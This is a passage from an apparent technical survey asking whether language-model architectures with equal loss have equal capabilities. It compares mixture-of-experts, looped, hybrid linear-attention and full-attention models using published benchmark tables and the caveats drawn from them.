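At equal compute, the mixture-of-experts model is better at both trivia and mathematics. At equal loss, it is better at trivia and equally good at mathematics. At equal total size, it is equally good at trivia and worse at mathematics. The mixture-of-experts design can therefore appear to help reasoning, harm it or make no difference, depending on what is held equal. Only the comparison at equal loss tests whether loss determines capability.

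### Experts and stored facts

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found roughly this pattern in trained models. The paper starts with a theoretical analysis of one-layer Transformers on a graph task. Given a list of links between points, the model has to determine whether a path of exactly two links joins a given start to a given end. The attention layer has to fit information about the neighbors of both points into a vector of limited width, which is the only input the experts receive. If the vector is too narrow, no number of experts can recover the missing information.

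A dense Transformer can solve the task if its width equals the number of points in the graph. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters has to be narrower, because the parameters in a layer grow with the square of its width. With $K$ experts, its width is

$$m_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{m_{\text{dense}}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

so a model with 64 experts is one-eighth as wide. Once $K$ exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input's length, the model is too narrow for a task that the dense model can solve. This is a result about equal size, and it applies only to models with one layer.

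In theory, a mixture-of-experts model can memorize with fewer active parameters than a dense model. Suppose a model must learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for $n$ random sequences. There are $2^n$ possible labelings, so a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$, and it uses all of them on every input. A mixture-of-experts model can divide the sequences among $K$ experts, each of which memorizes about $n/K$. With the best choice of $K$, it needs only about $\sqrt{nm}$ active parameters, where $m$ is its width. For a million sequences and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

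Small models trained directly on similar tasks behaved as the theory suggests. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on a phone book, then had them recite numbers without seeing it. How much the models could memorize depended on their total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. When models had to find the shortest path through a graph of 50 points, accuracy depended mostly on active parameters, and adding experts barely helped.

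They then pretrained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens, with one set for general text and another for mathematics. At equal total size, the two designs scored about the same on five tests of world knowledge, but the mixture-of-experts models did worse on commonsense questions and mathematics. At equal validation perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models nearly matched the dense models on commonsense and mathematics and were consistently better on world knowledge.

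The title's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models are parrots depends on comparing them with dense models of equal size. At equal loss, they knew more than dense models and reasoned about as well. The difference in knowledge is still evidence against the idea that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities. The comparison of Llama and Mamba had found the closest agreement on factual knowledge, but it included no mixture-of-experts models.

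The size of the knowledge advantage in other models is uncertain. The general training text included the tests' training sets, so it may have rewarded memorization more than ordinary pretraining text would. The main text also gives no estimate of how much scores vary between repeated runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the advantage appears across many models.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested for memorization in mathematics by comparing accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on similar new problems. Above about 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, even though every model was trained on those 6,319 problems only once.

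### Sparsity and mathematics

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, reached a different conclusion about equal loss. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Sparsity is the fraction of experts that a token does not use:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{active experts}}{\text{total experts}}$$

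All the models trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. Adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed steadily lowered the loss and improved scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, the test of likely continuations. On two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, scores improved at first, then got worse as the loss continued to fall.

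Models with the same training loss differed in mathematical ability, and those with more active experts did better. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, sparsity hardly mattered once the loss was equal. The models that did better at mathematics also used more computation per token, so the comparison did not hold compute equal. When Nakamura and colleagues held active parameters fixed instead, greater sparsity improved mathematical performance in small models and reduced it in larger ones. Programming tests showed the same pattern.

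These results suggest that reasoning needs both computation per token and enough training data per parameter. Mathematical performance was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Adding experts beyond that size leaves each one with too little training text. With more training data, the best design might therefore be sparser.

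This conflicts with *Mixture of Parrots*, in which models with equal loss differed in knowledge but did equally well in mathematics. One possible reason is the text used to measure the loss. Jelassi and colleagues tested mathematics on models trained mainly on mathematical text, so a low loss meant the models predicted mathematical text well. Nakamura and colleagues averaged the loss over a mixture, and extra experts could lower that average by storing facts from the other three-quarters of the mixture. Jelassi and colleagues also compared sparse models with dense ones, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared only sparse models.

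The decline in mathematics persisted when Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and, separately, when they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but the sparsest models still fell behind. The reinforcement learning result is less certain because the trend changed somewhat when the researchers removed GSM8K-related problems from the pretraining data.

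Some of these differences may not come from the architecture. In models with 16 experts and two active, a lower learning rate and smaller starting parameters gave better mathematical performance at the same training loss. The main runs all used one learning rate, and only the 16-expert design was tested with others, so the sparsest models may have needed different settings. Lower learning rates also led to sharper solutions, which does not fit the idea that flatter solutions are more useful at equal loss.

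GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of about 32% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Differences between neighboring models are therefore weak evidence. The rise and fall in scores across many designs is stronger evidence, although repeated runs would help establish where the peak is.

### Validation loss when data repeats

Jha, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that the task performance of dense and sparse models "loosely follows" their validation loss. They mainly studied repeated training data. To match compute, they compared models with the same number of active parameters and total training tokens, and they varied how much of the text was new. Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models when all the text was new, but worse once training repeated the same text 32 times.

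The following averages come from five runs of each model with about 80 million active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model used 4 of its 64 experts at a time. Task loss is the loss on the correct answers to test questions.

| Model | Passes over the text | Training loss | Held-out loss | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 | 1.93 | 28% |
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 | 1.78 | 28% |
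| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 | 2.63 | 26% |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 | 3.11 | 28% |

The four models rank in the same order on held-out loss and task loss, but their held-out losses span a very wide range and no two are equal. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.05 for held-out loss and 0.07 to 0.39 for task loss, so a modest effect of architecture at equal loss would be hard to see. Accuracy is no more informative, because even with a billion active parameters, only HellaSwag scores rose clearly above chance.

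The table also shows why models should be matched on held-out loss. The dense model trained on repeated text and the mixture-of-experts model trained without repetition had almost the same training loss, at 4.27 and 4.26, but their held-out losses differed by more than a nat. Nakamura and colleagues plotted scores against training loss, although validation loss also fell as training loss fell in their main experiments.

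### Wider feed-forward layers

Widening the feed-forward layers of a Transformer also adds storage, without using experts. These layers are usually four times as wide as the vectors passed between layers. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares standard models with models whose feed-forward layers are 32 times as wide as those vectors, at similar loss on text like the training text. The wider models did noticeably worse on most other tasks.

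Lu and colleagues deliberately compared the models at equal loss. Both models acquire their abilities by learning to predict the same text, so if one gains more ability from the same reduction in loss, its architecture is probably the reason. If the models were matched on size, compute or training steps instead, one might be more capable simply because it had learned to predict the text better. However, models with equal loss may have trained for different numbers of steps, which could also affect their abilities.

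They explain this result by pointing out that only attention combines information from different tokens. A wider feed-forward layer can lower the loss by learning more direct associations between a token and what usually follows it, which leaves less of the prediction to attention. To check this, they measured how much each kind of layer improved the prediction as a token passed through the network, and found that the feed-forward layers contributed more in the wider models.

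That alone would be only a correlation, so the researchers changed the balance directly. They moved part of the wide feed-forward layer inside the attention layer, where its output could affect the prediction only after attention had combined it with other tokens. As they moved more of it, models with the same loss on familiar text generally predicted unfamiliar text better. The trend did not hold for a GPT model with no ordinary feed-forward layer left, so some direct transformation seems useful.

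They applied the same change to a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. This time the original and modified models matched in pretraining loss, parameters, computation and training steps, but the modified model was better at predicting other kinds of text and at learning from a few examples. Differences in size or training can't explain this result, so it is better evidence about architecture than most comparisons at equal loss.

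### Reusing layers

Looping has the opposite effect, because it adds computation without adding parameters. For problems that need many steps, the extra computation might help more than additional stored facts.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala et al., 2025) compared a model that runs $k$ layers $L$ times with an ordinary model with $kL$ different layers. The two use about the same computation for each token, but the looped model has $1/L$ as many parameters in its layers. On constructed problems such as addition, the looped model almost matched the deeper one and was much better than an ordinary model with $k$ layers. In language modeling, it had worse perplexity than the deeper model but came close to it on reasoning tasks.

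The direct comparison is therefore at equal compute, but it also suggests how the models would compare at equal loss. If ordinary models become better at reasoning as their loss falls, an ordinary model with the looped model's higher loss would reason worse than the deeper model, and so worse than the looped model. The looped model should have less of an advantage in knowledge, because it has fewer parameters in which to store facts. A mixture of experts and a looped model with the same loss could thus be good at different things.

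*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* tested the idea at a larger scale, with looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The looped models matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. In controlled tests, looping did not increase how many facts a model could store per parameter, but it made the model better at combining stored facts. Some of these comparisons were between models of equal size, which gives the looped model more computation, and others were against larger models. The public models also differed in their training data. The results support the explanation, but they don't show whether loss predicts reasoning equally well in both designs.

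### Training on one skill at a time

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 4.1), argues that loss on natural text is a poor way to compare architectures because the text mixes many skills. Mamba models, for example, often have lower perplexity early in training because they memorize quickly, yet do badly at complex reasoning. Benchmark comparisons are also noisy. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the random seed could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while architectures typically differed by only 1 or 2.

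He instead pretrains small models from scratch on artificial text that requires a single skill, so they have no easier tokens on which to make up for a weakness in that skill. He uses five tasks and requires the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Capo trains the model on invented biographies and measures how many bits of information it stores per parameter. The table gives Allen-Zhu's reported accuracies on the other four tasks, for 12-layer models at the hardest setting of each task's first version. GLA is gated linear attention, a simple fixed-state design.

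| Task | What the model has to do | Transformer | GLA | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow four links through a shuffled list of 375 | 33% | 1% | 10% |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | 53% | 15% | 1% |
| Mano | Work out a long sum using memorized arithmetic tables | 33% | 22% | 87% |
| Lano | Write strings that follow a complex grammar | 79% | 20% | 46% |

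The Transformer is better at reasoning over its prompt, and Mamba-2 is much better at calculating with what it has memorized. The models had similar sizes and trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but they were not matched on loss. Still, the results show how two architectures could reach equal loss on mixed text, if one is better at predicting text that resembles Mano and the other is better at predicting text that resembles Depo.

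The gaps are far larger than 2 to 4 points, but the noise can also be large. On an easier setting of Brevo's second version, a Mamba-2 model with a width of 512 scored 95.6%, while one with a width of 768 scored 3.4%. Models often learn these tasks in sudden steps, and chance affects when each step happens. Allen-Zhu therefore tests four model sizes at three levels of difficulty and looks for patterns across all twelve results. He interprets these patterns as differences in how fast models learn a skill, since a model that fails might succeed with more training.

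A small addition changes the rankings considerably. Canon layers, which he named after the musical form, give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the layer computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

where the weights $w_i$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. An ordinary Transformer has to use attention even to find out what the previous word was. Canon layers add less than half a percent to its parameters, but they let it follow chains of links two to four times as long. They raised GLA from one link to four, which made it about as good as Mamba-2. When Allen-Zhu removed the short convolution that Mamba-2 already contains, its performance fell to GLA's level.

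Much of the apparent difference between the fixed-state designs in the table therefore came from a component that any of them could have. With Canon layers in every model, fixed-state models still stored about 40% more knowledge than Transformers, while Transformers followed chains two to four times as long.

The gain in reasoning depth seems to come from faster learning. In some runs, Canon layers helped greatly on questions with two or more links but made no difference on those with one. Putting them only in the first block gave a small part of the benefit. Allen-Zhu suggests that models learn long chains by building on shorter ones, and that Canon layers help the lower layers adjust as the task gets harder. He expects an ordinary Transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

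One of his results conflicts with the phone-book experiment in *Mixture of Parrots*. When each biography appeared 100 times in training, a model with 32 experts learned as little as a tenth of what a dense model did. He attributes this to slower learning, and adding Canon layers recovered at least half of the shortfall. The conflict between the studies may depend on the training procedure. It doesn't come from one study comparing models at equal size and the other at equal compute, because both measure memorization relative to total parameters.

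### Nearly equal perplexity at larger scale

*Physics of Language Models* (Part 4.2; Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested these predictions on natural text with 64 training runs. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and most trained on a trillion tokens. The study compares models of equal size trained on the same number of tokens, but several pairs also happen to have almost the same perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

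The table shows four such pairs. GLA5 and GDN2 are his improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet. The BabiLong questions are about facts scattered through a longer text, and some require combining several facts.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText perplexity | Average of 13 short tests | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.3 billion | 13.67 | 57.7 | 44.5 | 36.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.3 billion | 13.65 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
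| Transformer, 2 trillion tokens | 1.3 billion | 13.30 | 57.7 | 45.5 | 34.1 |
| Transformer with Canon | 1.3 billion | 13.17 | 58.9 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| Transformer | 3 billion | 11.45 | 62.3 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| GLA5 | 3 billion | 11.47 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with Canon | 8 billion | 9.19 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| GDN2 with Canon | 8 billion | 9.20 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 44.8 |

On the short tests, the models in each pair score within 1.2 points of each other. On MMLU they differ by at most 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 or 3 points by which a single model's score moved between checkpoints. For knowledge and common sense, these pairs support the view that equal loss means roughly equal ability, at least when the models differ in how they store earlier text rather than in parameter count.

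Results on BabiLong are less consistent. Two pairs of models score nearly the same, but the other two pairs differ by more than 10 points. One of those pairs consists of two Transformers, one of which has Canon layers and weaker position signals. A fairly small change to a Transformer may therefore affect reasoning over a longer text without much effect on loss. Allen-Zhu describes BabiLong scores as noisy, so measuring the difference well would require repeated runs.

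These pairs are also approximate because each figure is the best from two or three learning rates, so a model's perplexity and test score may come from different runs. In addition, WikiText covers only a small sample of the kinds of text the models trained on. The comparison would be cleaner if it used each run's loss on held-out text from its own training data.

A simpler reasoning test produced almost no usable differences between models. The prompt gave birth years for three people, linked three more people to them with statements like "Ann was born in the same year as Bob", and asked when one of the linked people was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within 5 points of guessing. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer and a fixed-state model with almost the same perplexity therefore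 differed by at least 10 points, but most of the Transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

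## Hybrid models at production scale

The 8-billion-parameter models that failed at phone-book lookup in the comparison by Waleffe and colleagues had no attention layers. Companies that put fixed-state layers into large models usually keep some full attention, which should let the model look up exact details. The laboratory results therefore don't directly show whether a hybrid can do as much as a Transformer with the same loss. Several developers have compared hybrids with Transformers at or near production scale, and they disagree about whether hybrids are as capable.

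### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI made the most detailed of these comparisons in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeping it as similar as possible to the institute's earlier Transformer, Olmo 3 7B. Three-quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention, with a window of 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, in the version that allows reflections, and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. Neither model uses full attention in every layer, so the experiment compares two ways of saving memory.

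The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web pages with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. If both figures refer to the end of Olmo 3's training, the hybrid was already ahead on MMLU when it reached Olmo 3's final loss. This is only weak evidence against the idea that equal loss means equal capabilities, because MMLU scores fluctuate during training and the two models would have been at different stages of the learning-rate schedule.

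The scores at the end of pretraining are also hard to explain by loss alone. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. DM Math tests mathematics and LBPP tests programming, and the institute used neither while developing Olmo 3.

| Measure | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on 11 text collections | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 |
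| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| DM Math | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| LBPP | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |

The hybrid is 3 to 5 points better on multiple-choice questions but 2 to 3 points worse at programming. If capabilities depended only on loss, it should be slightly better at everything. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there was only one large run of each design.

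The hybrid's deficits mostly disappeared after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. It then led in all five of the institute's main groups of tests, and it scored 6.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro. But the architecture was no longer the only difference, because for this stage Merrill and colleagues used the data mixture from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs.

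They also tested the models on RULER, a collection of artificial long-text tasks that includes several kinds of needle retrieval. YaRN and DroPE are methods for adapting a model's position signals to longer texts.

| Model | Method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

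The headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens reflects changes in both the architecture and the context-extension method. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6 points. That is still notable for a model with fixed-state layers, given how badly pure Mamba models do at retrieval. It doesn't show that the hybrid would beat a model with full attention in every layer, because most layers in Olmo 3 attend only within a limited window.

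### Expressive power and scaling

To find out why the hybrid learned faster, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters under identical conditions and fitted the usual scaling formula to their losses. In that formula, limited data adds $B/D^{\beta}$ to the loss, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.22, the fitted value of $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. If nothing else differs, the Transformer needs

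$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times as many tokens to reach the same loss. A 12% reduction in $B$ saves so much data because loss falls very slowly as data increases. The complete fits project a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion, far beyond the sizes in the experiment. These projections are uncertain. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the 95% interval for the difference in loss runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the Transformer's.

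Their explanation is that hybrids can express more kinds of computation. For example, a program might swap the values of several variables and then use one of them to pick an entry from a long list. Computing the result requires both state tracking and recall. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can do this for inputs of any length, while neither a Transformer nor a fixed-state model can, under the usual assumption about complexity classes. In small models trained directly on the task, the hybrid was almost perfectly accurate. Without reflections, its accuracy fell to 57% on the longest inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

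It is less obvious why this should help with MMLU. The paper's answer treats language modeling as a large number of separate tasks, some common and some rare. A model learns a task after seeing $T$ relevant tokens if its architecture can express the task, or a larger number $T'$ if it can only approximate the task, perhaps by memorizing common cases. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of tasks are inexpressible and learning any task lowers the loss on its tokens by $\Delta$, the coefficient in the scaling formula is proportional to

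$$\Delta\left[(1-\epsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \epsilon\,T'^{\,\beta}\right]$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore a smaller coefficient. The model also allows inexpressible tasks to need more parameters or reduce loss by less, but Merrill and colleagues think this simpler version fits their results best.

In this version, two architectures with equal loss would have different skills. The Transformer would have needed more text to reach that loss, so it would have learned more of the rare tasks it can express, but fewer of those it can't. The theory that explains the hybrid's lower loss is also a reason to doubt that loss determines capability.

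The evidence for the theory is mixed. Hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, which are less expressive, scaled worse than those with Gated DeltaNet. But Gated DeltaNet scaled about equally well with and without reflections, although reflections are supposed to make it more expressive. Merrill and colleagues also caution that they derived the theory from a simplified model of scaling rather than from how language models learn, and that more stable training may have contributed to the hybrid's gains.

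### Equal compute at one billion parameters

Bae and colleagues compared five designs with about 1 billion parameters, each trained with $4.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. They measured loss on held-out web text and averaged accuracy over five short tests. They then fine-tuned the models for three public tasks: summarizing long government reports, answering SQuAD questions, and answering TriviaQA questions.

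| Model | Loss | Short tests | Summaries | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0 | 20.6 | 54.7 | 51.9 |
| Mostly sliding-window attention | 2.724 | 53.8 | 18.9 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Mamba | 2.736 | 53.5 | 13.1 | 55.6 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0 | 19.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, both kinds within a layer | 2.709 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

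Mamba had a lower loss than the Transformer and did better on the short tests, but after fine-tuning it scored more than 15 points lower on TriviaQA and was much worse at summarizing. The sliding-window model had an even lower loss but scored 6 points lower on SQuAD. Both hybrids stayed close to the Transformer or beat it on every task. The alternating hybrid did so with only two attention layers among eleven Mamba layers.

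In the same study, an alternating hybrid trained on 60 billion tokens and Mamba trained on 73 billion tokens had nearly the same loss (2.735 and 2.736) and nearly the same average on the short tests (53.3% and 53.5%). The fine-tuning results still make it unlikely that the two architectures are interchangeable, although the fine-tuned hybrid had trained on more text and had a slightly lower loss.

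The hybrids were better than either parent design at finding a number hidden in a long text. They did well up to about 1.5 times the training length, whereas the Transformer failed almost completely beyond the training length. Mamba and the sliding-window model were poor at finding distant numbers, though they predicted long books well.

### Kimi Linear and Ring-linear

*Kimi Linear* (2025), a report from Moonshot AI, describes a larger hybrid with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. According to the report, the hybrid scored higher on all the tasks evaluated than a model with full attention in every layer, trained with the same recipe. The hybrid scored 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, and 84.3 against 81.3 on RULER with 128,000 tokens.

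A second hybrid in *Kimi Linear*, with Gated DeltaNet as its linear component, scored only 47.9 and 80.5, so hybrids with full attention in a quarter of their layers are not all equivalent. Since the comparison fixes the recipe but not the loss, the better hybrid may simply have learned to predict text better. The result is good evidence that a hybrid can replace a Transformer, but little evidence of how either would perform at a given loss. Moonshot was confident enough in the better hybrid to use the same kind of linear attention in the far larger Kimi K3.

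*Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports scaling curves for Ring-linear, a family of hybrid mixture-of-experts models. At every training budget tested, the hybrid had a lower training loss than a model with full attention in every layer. A design with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer also did well at large budgets.

The released models do not show whether this advantage in loss carries over to tasks, because Han and colleagues did not train them from scratch. To save money, they converted full-attention models already trained on 20 trillion tokens, then trained them on up to another trillion. The converted models recovered more than 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small deficits in reasoning and professional knowledge. Han and colleagues suggest that the additional training caused some forgetting.

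After post-training, the larger Ring-linear model, with 104 billion parameters, scored lower than its full-attention counterpart on 13 of 17 tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, but never by more than 1.1 points. On DROP, a reading test, it was 5.8 points ahead, while the smaller Ring-linear model was 5.4 points behind its own counterpart. This reversal suggests differences of several points can come from something other than the architecture. None of the 17 tests measures retrieval from a very long text.

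### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, started with a hybrid and then abandoned the design. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear attention in which old information fades at a fixed rate. The later M2 has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

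While MiniMax was developing the hybrid, small versions matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, mathematics problems and LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax then devised tests that took less compute and tracked this weakness, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the company did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other, undiscovered weaknesses.

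This is a direct warning against judging architectures by summary measures, but MiniMax did not publish scores for the multi-hop deficits. It also had practical reasons to prefer full attention, since linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision and had less mature software.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for a different experiment. MiniMax took models with the M2 architecture, replaced some of the full attention with sliding windows, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. In the RULER tasks in the table, the model has to find the most common words in a long list or retrieve several hidden items. In the translation test, it has to learn a rare language from material in its prompt.

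| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens, common words | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens, several items | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens, common words | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens, several items | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
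| Translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The two models' scores are indistinguishable in the first four rows and far apart in most of the others. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that full attention is not always better, since the two models tie on RULER at 32,000 tokens. After fine-tuning, the hybrid scored 4.5 points lower on fixing real software bugs and 11.5 points lower on one customer-service task, but about 5 points higher on another.

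The table shows that two models can score similarly on MMLU and mathematics, the kind of scores that loss predicts best, and still differ by 18 points on a long-text task. It can't show directly that models with equal loss differ, because MiniMax matched the two models on benchmarks and did not report their losses. The average loss on ordinary text would probably not have revealed this gap, because few tokens depend on something 100,000 tokens earlier.

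The experiment may also exaggerate the architecture's effect. According to MiniMax, the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. A model that loses some of those heads when it is converted might do worse than one trained with sliding windows from the start.

MiniMax's next model, M3, uses sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the earlier text. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse*, which analyzes a diagram of the design, concludes that M3 selects blocks of text and applies ordinary attention to their original keys and values. The cache still grows with the text. The design reduces computation without returning to a constant-size memory, which is consistent with MiniMax's earlier doubts about linear attention.

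### What each kind of layer contributes

Disabling one kind of layer at a time can help show why loss and task scores can diverge in a hybrid. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) does this in two small public models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear-attention layers and 6 full-attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a Mamba-2 path side by side.

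| Model | What remains | Loss | Perplexity | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Everything | 2.03 | 7.6 | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 | No linear attention | 12.50 | 268,337 | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | No full attention | 6.44 | 625 | 21% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1 | Everything | 1.73 | 5.6 | 57% | 40% |
| Falcon-H1 | No Mamba-2 | 5.69 | 295 | 22% | 3% |
| Falcon-H1 | No attention | 2.88 | 17.7 | 23% | 0% |

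Removing the fixed-state component raises perplexity far more than removing attention does, but both removals lower task scores by about the same amount. Borobia and colleagues infer that the fixed-state layers contribute most to predicting the next token, while attention remains important for tasks.

The Qwen result is weak evidence for this, because the experiment removed three times as many linear layers as attention layers, along with each removed layer's feed-forward part. When the researchers removed six random layers but kept the first layer, perplexity averaged about 350, compared with 625 when they removed the six attention layers. The first layer is linear, and it may account for much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of layer.

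Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because every block has both an attention path and a Mamba-2 path, and the feed-forward parts stay in place when either is removed. Even there, both damaged models score at chance on MMLU, so those scores can't be used to tell which component matters more. Restricting the removal to the middle third of the blocks avoids this problem. Removing attention there reduced the mathematics score from 40% to zero, while removing Mamba-2 reduced it only to 28%. MMLU scores were similar after the two changes, at 44% and 45%. Attention in those blocks therefore seems to matter particularly for working through a problem, at least in this model.

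These experiments damage a finished model, which is very different from training a model without the component. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) address matched loss more directly in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained a Transformer and six hybrids at several sizes. The hybrids alternated full attention with sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or with one of three fixed-state designs. They measured both validation loss and LongPPL, which is perplexity on only the tokens that distant text helps to predict.

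The validation loss curves of all seven architectures almost coincided. The LongPPL curves were far apart early in training, with the 2,048-token window doing worst, but came together as training continued. So hybrids with equal average loss can differ in how well they use distant text, though the difference may be temporary.

Qiao and colleagues attribute both findings to the full-attention layers that all the hybrids share. When they limited those layers to about the last 2,048 tokens, LongPPL rose sharply. Limiting the other layers in the same way had little effect, even in hybrids whose fixed-state layers could in principle carry information from any distance. A large sliding window slows learning because it already covers most of what helps predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training signal for long-range retrieval.

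Qiao and colleagues removed the position signals from the full-attention layers of a hybrid with 128-token windows. Validation loss barely changed, and in a model with 660 million parameters the average over 19 short tests stayed at 41.3, but the score on RULER's needle tasks rose from 65.9 to 82.3. Because the models share the same data and layer types, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that a design choice can affect retrieval with almost no effect on loss. However, the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the gap might shrink with more training.

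*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of which layers retrieve. In tiny hybrids trained to copy digits across gaps of 64 or 8,192 tokens, the linear-attention layers learned to retrieve first, which reduced the errors that the attention layers could have learned from. When the researchers stopped updating the linear layers partway through training, the attention layers quickly began to retrieve. Attention also took over when long gaps dominated the training data, so which layers retrieve depends on the data as well as the architecture.

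Shen and colleagues then pretrained hybrids with up to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, freezing the linear layers at the start to give attention an advantage. This improved retrieval but also lowered the loss, so loss and capability changed together, unlike in the experiment with position signals.

### Comparing the large models

The favorable and unfavorable reports conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things.

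| Comparison | Layers added to full attention | How the hybrid was made | Result on long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo Hybrid* | Gated DeltaNet | Trained from scratch | Better at 64,000 tokens |
| *Kimi Linear* | Newer linear attention | Trained from scratch | Better at 128,000 tokens |
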